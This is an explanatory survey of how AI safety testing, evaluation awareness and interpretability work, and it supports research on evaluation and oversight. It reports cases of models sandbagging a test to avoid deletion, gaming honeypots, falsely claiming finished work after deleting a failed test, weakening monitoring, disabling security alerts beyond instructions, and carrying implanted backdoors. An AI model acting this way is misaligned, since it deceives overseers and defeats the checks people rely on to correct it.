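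Expert time is expensive, so red teams cover fewer areas than automated tests and usually try each scenario only once. A system's answer often changes over many repeated tries, so a single try is weak evidence that a scenario is safe. Before February 2025, UK AISI wrote that the science was too immature for independent testing to certify a system as safe.

Developers now use other models for much of the search. Anthropic released an auditing tool called Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A person writes a short seed instruction, such as one to test whether the model will hide a mistake from its employer. An auditor model then plays the user, invents tools for the target model and makes up their results. According to Anthropic, the auditor can also roll back a conversation and try another approach. A judge model scores the transcripts.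 Anthropic reported that in Petri's first trial, on 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions, the tool elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse.

Petri can reach situations its users never imagined, because the auditor improvises. It still begins with a seed, so it is better at finding new examples of a suspected kind of misconduct than a new kind. People have to keep extending the seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make the tests harder for models to recognise. In May 2026 the company handed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit evaluator, according to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026).

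Researchers hide faults in models to find out what auditors miss. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 56 models with implanted behaviours, such as a secret loyalty, that the models do not admit to when asked. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's auditing procedure on models that the company had trained to sabotage it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and did not flag either of the two harmless models. This is encouraging, but a method that caught only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time. The researchers also had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing. Tests with implanted faults are also limited to faults that someone has thought of.

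### Auditing ordinary conversations

Red teams and Petri create unusual situations on purpose. OpenAI has also looked for unlisted failures in ordinary use, where nobody has to guess which situations matter. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an older ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. An automated auditor then searched the replies for misbehaviour that wasn't on the company's list.

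In a trial on past data, this audit would have exposed "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1 before its release. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training in a way its developers did not intend. OpenAI already knew about the behaviour when it ran the trial, so the result is weaker evidence than a new discovery. Once the behaviour was listed, the company could forecast its rate, but not reliably. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product.

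The size of the sample limits what the audit can find. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new behaviour at about 3 in 100,000 conversations. On a service that handles a billion queries a day, a behaviour just below that rate could occur nearly 30,000 times daily.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes another OpenAI method, which works only after release. AI judges picked out conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then assessed whether ChatGPT had done something to cause it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's written rules for its models. The judges found faults they had not been told to look for. In one conversation, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours. In another, it misread an ambiguous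 request and wrote a spreadsheet program that deleted the user's data.

### Asking easy questions many times

Testers can also find unlisted failures by repeating and rewording questions that a model seems able to answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google researchers, does this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. To pass a family, a model had to answer all four versions correctly four times each.

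| Model | Correct on a single try | Families passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best of the 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but passed only 85.8% of families on average. Some drop is inevitable, since a model that is right 99% of the time has only an 85% chance of being right 16 times in a row. The size of the drop shows what kind of errors a model makes. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were scattered at random, its 97.8% single-try score would give a pass rate of about 70%. It passed 92.4% of families because it got a few questions wrong nearly every time and almost never missed the rest. Users can learn to avoid errors that recur on the same question, but they can't see scattered ones coming.

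About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and longer reasoning did little to help. Reasoning at length instead of briefly raised the share of mathematical and rule-following families that Gemini 4 Carbon passed from 55.1% to 97.5%, but raised the share of vision families it passed only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

These scores do not measure everyday reliability, because the researchers kept only questions that had made at least one model fail during development. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested how consistently they would answer the variants. People and models also struggled with different tasks. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while counting objects was easy for people and hard for models. Testers who concentrate on what people find difficult will therefore spend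 some of their effort on tasks that models do well, and may overlook some that models fail.

### What counts as bad

A search can detect a failure only if it has a standard for what counts as one. The methods use different standards, and each can miss failures that its standard permits.

| Method | What it can discover | Standard of "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts and rare-output estimates | How often a named behaviour will occur | A definition fixed before the test |
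| Red teaming by people | New routes to a known harm, and sometimes a new harm | The experts' judgement |
| Petri | New examples of broad kinds of misconduct | The seed instruction and the judge model's scoring |
| Simulated deployment | New misbehaviour in ordinary use, if common enough | The auditing model's idea of misbehaviour |
| Users' reactions | Faults that upset people after release | A worsening mood, then the company's rules |
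| Repeated and reworded questions | Unreliable performance on easy tasks | A known right answer |

Some of these standards are open to dispute. Petri's first results listed whistleblowing among the misaligned behaviours, but people could reasonably disagree about whether a model that discovers serious fraud should report it. Users' reactions are a poor guide to harm done to other people. Sheahan describes a user who wanted help writing a message that asked for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judges caught it only because the user's messages sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". Faults that please users would also be slow to show up in their reactions.

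Human testers have the advantage that they can object to a model's behavior before they can define the problem, as some of OpenAI's testers did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. A vague objection is easy to overrule, but it can be the first sign of a failure nobody has listed.

### Estimating what remains unseen

A developer with a long record of failures can estimate how much the search has yet to turn up. The method dates from the Second World War, and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, credited it to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate says that

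chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / total number of failures recorded

Suppose a developer has recorded 500 failures and sorted them into types, and 40 of the types have appeared only once. The chance that the next failure will be of a new type is about 40/500, or 8%.

This works because the next failure should be much like one picked at random from the 500. If the one picked had been the last to arrive, it would have been new only if none of the other 499 was of the same type. That is true of 40 of the 500, so the next failure has about an 8% chance of being new. With a record of this size, luck alone could easily move the estimate by two or three percentage points.

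The 8% is a share of failures. If the model fails on one query in 1,000, then about 8 queries in 100,000 will produce a failure of an unseen type. We can't tell from the estimate whether these failures belong to dozens of types or thousands, or how serious they are. The estimate also depends on how the developer sorts failures into types. A developer who counts all jailbreaks as one type will have fewer types seen only once, and so a lower estimate, than one who counts each trick as a separate type.

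The estimate holds only while the developer keeps searching in the same way, because it depends on the next failure coming from the same source as the earlier ones. Suppose a red team uses one reliable trick to produce 500 more failures, all of a type already on the list. The estimate falls to 40/1,000, or 4%, although the team has learned nothing about what it has missed. If the team instead starts testing images after months of testing only text, most of the failures it finds may be new, regardless of the estimate. Updating the model also makes the estimate less reliable, since the update may remove some types of failure and introduce others.

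An auditor can use a record from a random sample of real use to make an estimate for real use, as long as they would recognise the new failures, but a red team's record supports an estimate only for further red teaming of the same kind.

### When searchers share blind spots

Forecasts narrow the uncertainty about how often a named failure will occur. Red teams, audits and repeated questions reveal previously unknown failures, and the Good-Turing estimate indicates how much more the same search would find. None of these methods can measure the failures that every searcher would miss.

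Suppose a serious failure is as likely to exist as not, and that an auditor would find it 80% of the time if it did. After one auditor finds nothing, the chance that the failure exists drops from 50% to about 17%. How much four more auditors would add depends on whether they tend to miss the same things:

| How the five auditors' blind spots overlap | Chance that all five miss an existing failure | Chance that it exists after all five find nothing |
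|---|---|---|
| No overlap: they search independently | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| One such failure in ten is invisible to all of them | 10% | 9% |
| Complete overlap: they always miss the same failures | 20% | 17% |

Each auditor finds the failure 80% of the time in every row, so testing the auditors individually would not reveal the difference between rows. In the middle row, adding a hundred more auditors of the same kind would still leave the chance at 9%.

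AI models seem to share some blind spots. In one family of questions in Humanity's First Exam, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. Models failed that version in 78 of 108 attempts, and the other three versions in a combined 11 of 324. A mistake in the answer key could produce this pattern, but the family had passed a manual check. Kelly and colleagues found a weaker form of the pattern across the benchmark. In families where at least three models failed, the hardest version accounted for an average of 61% of the failures, compared with the 43% expected if each model had failed on a random version.

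Shared blind spots matter more as models take over auditing. In OpenAI's simulated deployments, GPT-5 graded the replies of other models in the GPT-5 series, so any behaviour that the whole series wrongly rates as acceptable could pass unnoticed. Human reviewers can check a sample, but often not the whole record. When the evaluator METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, it had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, some millions of words or word fragments long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis and was still unsure whether the AI's account was accurate.

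Developers can reduce the overlap by using searchers that work in different ways, such as models from other companies, human experts, users' complaints and tools that examine a model's internals. Several of these could still miss the failures of a target model that recognises tests and behaves well in them. But variety can still help. Researchers found the ring attack on KataGo, which years of ordinary play had missed, when they tried a different kind of search.

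## Do test results carry over to real use?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that tests before release often fail to predict how an AI system will perform in real use. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, explains that this can happen because test scores are inflated or because test conditions differ materially from real ones. Both problems also occur in other kinds of testing. A newer problem is that language models increasingly recognise tests, and some behave differently when they do.

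### Ordinary causes

Test questions sometimes leak into a model's training data, which is known as contamination. Suppose a model can work out the answers to 60% of the questions on a 1,000-question test, but it saw 300 typical ones in training and has memorised their answers. Its score is

300 + 0.6 × 700 = 720

or 72%. Users who ask similar but new questions will get right answers only 60% of the time.

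A test can also go out of date as people find new uses for a model, or it can leave out the tools and kinds of user involved in real use. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a team that wants a model for cybersecurity work and tests it by having it design a company's defences. The model takes the task to be real, but the test is still a poor guide because the team then uses the model in a different security role.

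Testing on a more representative sample of tasks reduces these errors. This may not be enough if the model can distinguish tests from real use, since it could then behave differently on the same task.

### How researchers measure recognition

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

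Newer models are better than their predecessors at recognizing when they are being tested. UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, compared with 72% for the model before it (O'Brien, *Evaluation Awareness*). Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, put models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI through fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that test awareness in Chinese models rose from near zero to close to the American level within a few months.

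Researchers can also search a model's chain of thought for remarks about being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) did this for successive versions of OpenAI's o3 during the part of its training meant to make it more capable. On alignment tests, the share of answers with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI had not trained this version on alignment tests, so the model had not learned to recognise them from practice.

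Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect that the cause is more general. Training rewards high scores, and a model can often score higher by working out how a task will be graded. They call this reasoning "metagaming", after players of tabletop games who act on knowledge from outside the game. It became more common even on tasks where the model's reasoning did not get longer. It was also hard to spot, because the model began to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be checking its work.

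A third method looks for awareness of being tested in a model's internal activity. Anthropic used it on Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes as the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked awareness of a test to a particular choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports scores of 6 or more in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

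These percentages shouldn't be read as a single trend, because each method counts something different, but they agree on the direction. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also reports that each new generation of the company's models shows more awareness, according to SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, a consultant's commentary.

### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

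A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than its predecessor, but O'Brien reports that it disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Counting only these disclosures would have suggested that awareness was falling. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found almost no stated awareness in most of the open-weight models it surveyed, and warns that monitoring a model's output will miss any awareness that the model acts on but doesn't state. A model that doesn't mention a test isn't necessarily concealing its awareness, since it may have no reason to mention it.

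Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does, and when it does, the change can go either way. In some cases, models behave better when they think someone is checking. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested made covert harmful behaviour more common, and adding awareness made it less common. But Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, note that a model may also comply more readily with harmful requests in a test, because nothing real seems to be at stake.

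A model may even have a reason to fail a test. O'Brien describes a chemistry test in which o3 found a note saying that developers would delete models with high scores. The model worked out all the right answers, then submitted a failing set. Such deliberate underperformance, called sandbagging, could make a dangerous model look harmless.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared a late stage of o3's capability training with the version OpenAI deployed. In one test, which gave the model a chance to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of answers and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a version of the sandbagging test, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Metagaming and misaligned actions moved together in both tests, whereas one would expect them to move in opposite directions if awareness of being tested simply made the model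 act well. In the first test, the model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about the grading. The researchers could not yet tell which.

This is why cheema criticises Anthropic's 43% figure. It suggests how often awareness influenced some choice, but Anthropic's report offers little or no estimate of whether the influence made Mythos 5.2 look safer or less safe, or by how much. Readers therefore don't know which way to adjust the company's test results for awareness.

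### OpenAI's comparison of tests with real work

One way to find the direction is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour at work. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, did this at OpenAI for six models. They studied agents on long tasks that run into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and have to decide how to respond. For each model they compared

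gap = success rate in the test − success rate in comparable decisions during real use

Suppose an agent heeds 60% of warnings in a test and 85% of similar warnings in real use. The gap (test rate minus real-use rate) is −25 percentage points, so the test makes the agent look less safe than it is.

All six models had lower success rates in the tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was checking. This suggested that a model's beliefs about the test's purpose might matter more than its awareness of being tested.

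To check, Hsu and Arnesen changed what they told the models. Saying only that the agent was being evaluated did not significantly change performance. Performance rose substantially when they stated the correct objective and fell substantially when they stated an incorrect one. SEIKOURI reports that one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, succeeded 92% of the time when told that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 18% when told that the same test was about resisting prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material the agent will read.

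The model may have treated the warnings as planted text, which would explain the size of that drop. An agent watching for prompt injection has good reason to ignore an unexpected instruction in a file, but ignoring it was the wrong response in this test.

The study's intervention is good evidence of cause and effect, because only the stated objective changed. But it doesn't show how much of the original gap came from wrong guesses about the objective. The comparison with real use depends on how well the researchers matched the situations. If real warnings were clearer than the ones in the tests, or real tasks were easier, models would do better in real use even if they couldn't recognize a test. Outsiders can't easily check the matching, because the records of real use are private.

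The tests erred on the side of caution, but a developer who trains a model until its scores improve could still be misled by such tests. The model might learn to heed warnings, or it might only get better at guessing what each test is for.

### The Fable 5.2 experiment

Eight days after OpenAI's study, a post on the forum LessWrong reported contrary evidence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes running Claude models in a honeypot, a test environment that tempts a model to misbehave, in this case by taking a shortcut that amounts to cheating. Then peralice added one line at the start of the instructions: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

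| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took the shortcut with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line made little difference to the older model's rate but cut the newer model's by about four-fifths. Four days earlier, peralice had described this as something current models did not do.

The author, peralice, calls the work "very tentative" because it took only a couple of days. The runs are expensive, so the main result comes from a single honeypot and a single added line. In the earlier experiments, that line had been the most informative change, so peralice chose it. The honeypot was also very obvious and unlike the situations models usually encounter. The post's original title called Fable 5.2 "Very, Very Paranoid", but peralice changed it after a reader's comment, no longer sure the description was right.

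Across a benchmark of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs, while the next best model, Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. But other results in the post make it less likely that Fable 5.2 has simply become more honest. It exploited a scoring flaw in an ordinary programming task that peralice ran as a control, and in some honeypot runs it claimed to have used numbers slightly different from those in its code. In peralice's view, Fable 5.2 makes false claims and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

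### Why the two results differ

OpenAI's tests made models look worse than they were in real use, while Fable 5.2 looked better with the added line than without it. Both results make sense if models try to do what they think a test rewards. A model will then do well if it guesses the test's purpose correctly, but may do badly if it guesses wrong, even if it would have handled the same situation properly in real use.

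The wording of the line supports this reading because it describes the benchmark as a measure of behaviour, which is a strong hint in an environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The experiment may therefore be closer to OpenAI's condition of stating the correct objective than to merely announcing a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in a Chinese open-weight model, Qwen3-32B. On a set of safety questions, the model sometimes reasoned that a request was testing its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes that it was testing its boundaries. It complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case.

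This explanation is still a guess. The two experiments used different models and different tasks, and Fable 5.1 hardly responded to the same line. Hsu and Arnesen compared tests with real work, so their study is evidence of how far those tests misjudged those six models. The experiment by peralice compared two versions of one test. It showed that a single sentence can change a score a great deal, but it provided no evidence about real use. The 34% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often Fable 5.2 cheats at work. The model may have suspected a test in some of the runs without the line, so its rate in real use could be higher.

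The gap varied among OpenAI's six models, and Fable 5.1 and 5.2 reacted very differently to the same sentence. A developer therefore can't rely on measuring the gap once and correcting later scores by that amount, because a correction worked out for one model could make the estimate for the next one worse.

### More realistic tests

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey, lists three ways to reduce this threat: make tests more like deployment, limit what models learn about tests in training, and suppress their awareness that they are being tested. The last usually means altering the model's internal activity.

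*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that an implausible task gives a test away more than an unrealistic scenario does. Adding staff names and a folder of old emails may therefore help little if nobody would ask an AI agent to do the task. In the same study, removing instructions that prompted models to reflect on their own thinking made awareness of being tested disappear, even in capable models. This fix is easy, but it works only for tests that contain such instructions, and it makes the test differ from real use if the real product has them too.

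Plausible tasks take expert time to write, and SEIKOURI points out that a set-up that looked real to one generation of models can look staged to the next. Some of the most important situations are hard to make plausible at all. For example, a developer may want to know what a model would do with a chance to disable its own monitoring. Few real jobs offer such a chance so readily, and giving the model real access to the monitoring would create the danger that the test is meant to assess.

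Keeping descriptions of tests out of the training data would probably help less than it seems. Developers would have to filter out research papers, news stories and forum posts about them. Also, o3's awareness of alignment tests rose during training that included no such tests. If metagaming generally helps a model earn rewards, the model could work out that it is being tested without having read about tests.

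### Tests built from real usage

Developers can test models in real situations instead of inventing them. In OpenAI's simulated deployments, a new model writes the next reply in old conversations from the company's private records. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether outsiders could do the same with public data. It uses WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to their release.

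The researchers had each of five OpenAI models write a new final reply to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. Another model judged the replies for 19 kinds of misconduct, and the researchers compared the rates with those in at least 200,000 real conversations per model. For the three newest models, the predictions were off by a factor of about three on average. With an error of that size, a predicted rate of one failure in 10,000 replies might mean a true rate of three in 10,000 or one in 30,000. About 95% of all predictions were within a factor of 11. This is surprisingly accurate, given that the conversations were two or three years old and many were very short.

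In the six categories of misconduct most relevant to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work or making false claims about tools, the method's errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat contains few long tasks with tools, and no one has checked a comparable public collection of agents' work against private data.

Outside evaluators also usually can't read a model's chain of thought, but hiding it from the judge raised the average error only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error grew most for predictions of how often a model concealed its uncertainty, as one would expect, since the judge needs to know how uncertain the model was.

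Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several companies and compared the result with a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. How safely a model behaves in ordinary conversations may predict how safely it behaves in Petri's high-stakes scenarios. Or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as made-up facts, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about rare, dangerous behaviour. The researchers do not know which explanation is right.

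For tests built from real usage, protecting privacy is a bigger difficulty than inventing test cases, because someone has to collect, anonymise and protect the conversations. The tests also depend on a good judge, and they go out of date when users change their habits, as The Decoder notes in its report on OpenAI's method.

Developers can also build tests from particular failures. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model, then built tests from the failures its staff had exposed. Improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use, which is direct evidence that some test results carry over. But such tests can only be built after something has gone wrong, and they cover the kinds of failure the company has already noticed.

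### Measurement after release and limited release

The most direct way to learn how a model behaves in real use is to watch it there. OpenAI has started to track the gap between its safety tests and real use, and outsiders can do some of this work too. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding agent sessions for the evaluator Transluce, drawn from the public collection SWE-chat and from Transluce's own staff. An AI judge checked whether agents oversold their success or weakened the monitoring or review of their work without permission, and it marked flagrant or consequential cases as severe.

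| Behaviour | Severe cases, SWE-chat | Severe cases, Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening monitoring or review | 1.9% of sessions | 0.0% of sessions |
| Overselling success | 1.8% of sessions | 0.1% of sessions |

In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the whole set. The two columns differ, and the groups they describe may have had different users, tasks and models, so a single rate for "real use" would be misleading. A judge that reads transcripts will miss any harm that leaves no trace in them.

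Models rarely seem to discuss tests or oversight in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed this behavior, called metagaming, in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations at OpenAI and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These low rates make records of real use better evidence than most tests, although they count only what the models wrote down. The researchers also warn that a model might behave well only where it believes someone is monitoring it. The developer's records would then look good while the model misbehaved elsewhere, such as in a customer's private system that keeps no logs.

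The main drawback of measuring after release is that users bear the harm while the evidence comes in. Limited release reduces this harm by starting with staff or selected customers. It can also expose failures that no test was designed to find. SEIKOURI cites a case from OpenAI's internal use in which an agent, told not to send Slack messages, disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them too.

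A limited release delays the developer's income and everyone else's access, and a small trial produces too few sessions to reveal rare failures. The participants also don't represent later users. Staff know the model's weaknesses and may work around them without reporting them. Selected customers have contracts and reputations to protect, so they seldom try to misuse the product. Most attackers, and most people who use the model in ways its developer never considered, start using it only after the general release.

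## Can examining a model's internals reveal what tests miss?

Tests and records of real use reveal a failure only after some input has triggered it. But the parameters that would produce the failure are already in the model, so someone who could read them might find the fault before that happens. If a researcher found that the cow classifier has units that respond to a photo agency's logo and raise the "camel" score, they would know about the fault without having a photograph of a cow with the logo.

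Interpretability researchers hope to find what tests miss by explaining a model's behaviour from its internal computations. This matters most for models that can tell when they are being tested, because a model that behaves well only under observation must still contain whatever would make it behave differently elsewhere. Amodei hopes that looking inside models could let developers block jailbreaks systematically instead of finding them one at a time.

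### Probes

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from these numbers. A developer who wants to detect harmful requests could build one as follows:

1. Collect requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless.
2. Run each request through the model and save the activations *a* from one layer.
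3. Find weights *w* and a constant *b* that make the score *w*·*a* + *b* high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones.
4. Calculate the score for each new request and flag those above zero.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, and the fitted weights were 2 and −1 with a constant of −0.5. A request with activations 1.5 and 0.4 would score 3 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 2.1, so the probe would flag it. One with activations 0.2 and 0.9 would score −1 and pass.

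Probes add almost no computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he had become a convert to this "really boring technique" because it works. But a probe can only detect a property that someone has thought of and labelled. It may also respond to something that merely accompanies the property, such as the weapon names that appear in dangerous requests, and so flag a history student's question. To build a probe for deception, researchers also need examples of a model deceiving people, and examples staged for training may not resemble real deception.

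### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who don't know what to look for need a method that starts without a list. Reading the units one by one doesn't work, probably because of superposition, the crowding of features into too few units that Gorton and Lewis blame for adversarial examples. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the features again. It turns the activations *a* into a much longer list of features *f*, then rebuilds the activations from the features:

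*f* = max(0, *Wa* + *b*)
*â* = *Vf* + *c*

Training adjusts *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* to minimise

‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ × (sum of the features)

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations and the second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each set of activations with a few features out of many. Researchers then read the text that activates a feature most strongly and label the feature accordingly, such as "security risks".

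A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct data accurately without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from features they had chosen, so they could check the results against the true features. Three of the four leading designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of those features. Similarly, a surveyor in a town whose streets all run north–south or east–west could record every address exactly by measuring along the two diagonals, even though no street runs diagonally. Researchers don't know the true features of a real language model, so they can't directly measure how many a sparse autoencoder misses.

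Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used to build the detector. The autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes. Because of this result and parallel work, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) likewise matched the autoencoders' results with simpler methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*

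Kantamneni and colleagues also found that simpler methods did about as well as sparse autoencoders on tasks closer to discovery, such as spotting misleading correlations in a dataset. These tasks are a somewhat fairer test than comparisons with probes, because the main attraction of sparse autoencoders is that they might reveal something nobody has labelled.

### Tracing one answer

Features show what a model is representing, but not how it gets from a question to an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced that route in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, by drawing what they call attribution graphs:

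1. They trained a more readable stand-in for part of the model, with 30 million features.
2. For each prompt, they added "error nodes", which make up the difference between the stand-in and the original but have no interpretation.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer.
4. They dropped the weak connections and grouped features with related meanings.
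5. They went back to the original model, suppressed or replaced some of the groups, and checked whether the answer changed as the graph predicted.

One of their graphs was for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model seemed to work out by way of Texas. The graph describes the stand-in, so on its own it couldn't rule out that the original had simply memorised the sentence. The interventions were a better test:

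| Change to the original model's activity | What the model then answered |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress "Dallas" | Capitals of other states |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Sacramento |

The last row is hard to explain unless the model first looks up the state and then its capital. But the graph contained a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model was also using a shortcut.

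Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they captured only a small part of what the model was doing. A trained reader usually needs an hour or two to understand the graph for a single prompt. At one hour each, 10,000 prompts would take about five years of full-time work.

Some of the gaps matter for safety. In one case, a jailbreak hid a dangerous word in the initials of a phrase, and the model began to comply before it refused. The graph showed how the model had assembled the word letter by letter. It could not show why the refusal mechanism did not activate sooner, because the graph includes only active features. The original method also left out what determines which earlier words the model draws on. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added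 part of this explanation.

Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation, so finding nothing is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and an inspection would detect the danger 20% of the time. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls only to about 8.2%. With a 90% detection rate, it would fall to about 1.1%. Finding a dangerous mechanism would be much stronger evidence, if interventions confirmed it.

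### A planted objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a secret aim to test whether auditors could uncover it without being told about it. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second system that scores its answers. The researchers added documents to the training data about a fictional study of reward models' quirks, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. They then trained the language model to exploit some of these quirks and penalised it for mentioning them. It also began to exploit quirks it had not been trained to exploit, for example by ending a poem with a verse about the poem. It had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

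Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three had access to the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the aim, using sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth could only send the model queries, as a customer would, and failed. This is good evidence that deeper access helps auditors. It is weaker evidence that interpretability in particular helps, because the successful teams could also search documents that described the model's quirks, and only one team worked without either kind of access.

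Lindsey and colleagues later studied the mechanism in the same kind of model. A feature representing the reward models' quirks was active in all 100 short conversations, whatever the subject, but in only one when they gave the model the same text without the conversation format. A developer could run many ordinary conversations without seeing the aim in the answers, even though it was visible inside the model each time. Suppressing this feature and several related ones cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. However, these researchers knew what they were looking for, unlike the four teams.

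The teams in the original experiment also knew there was something to find. An auditor who finds nothing in an ordinary model can't tell whether the model is safe or the search was too short. An aim that arises by accident may also be harder to find than the one in the experiment. If a model learns to please its graders simply because that earns rewards, its training data may contain no document describing the aim, and the aim may not correspond to one neatly labelled feature.

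### The dispute over interpretability

In an April 2025 essay, Amodei hoped for something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. The best argument for this hope is that such a tool might reveal failures nobody has thought to test for. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a simple tool such as a probe may be enough to test the right hypothesis about a model, but that thinking of the hypothesis is difficult and gets harder as models become more capable. A method that maps mechanisms without starting from a hypothesis can find ones nobody would have guessed, as theirs sometimes did. They regard their current success rate as a lower limit on what such tools can achieve.

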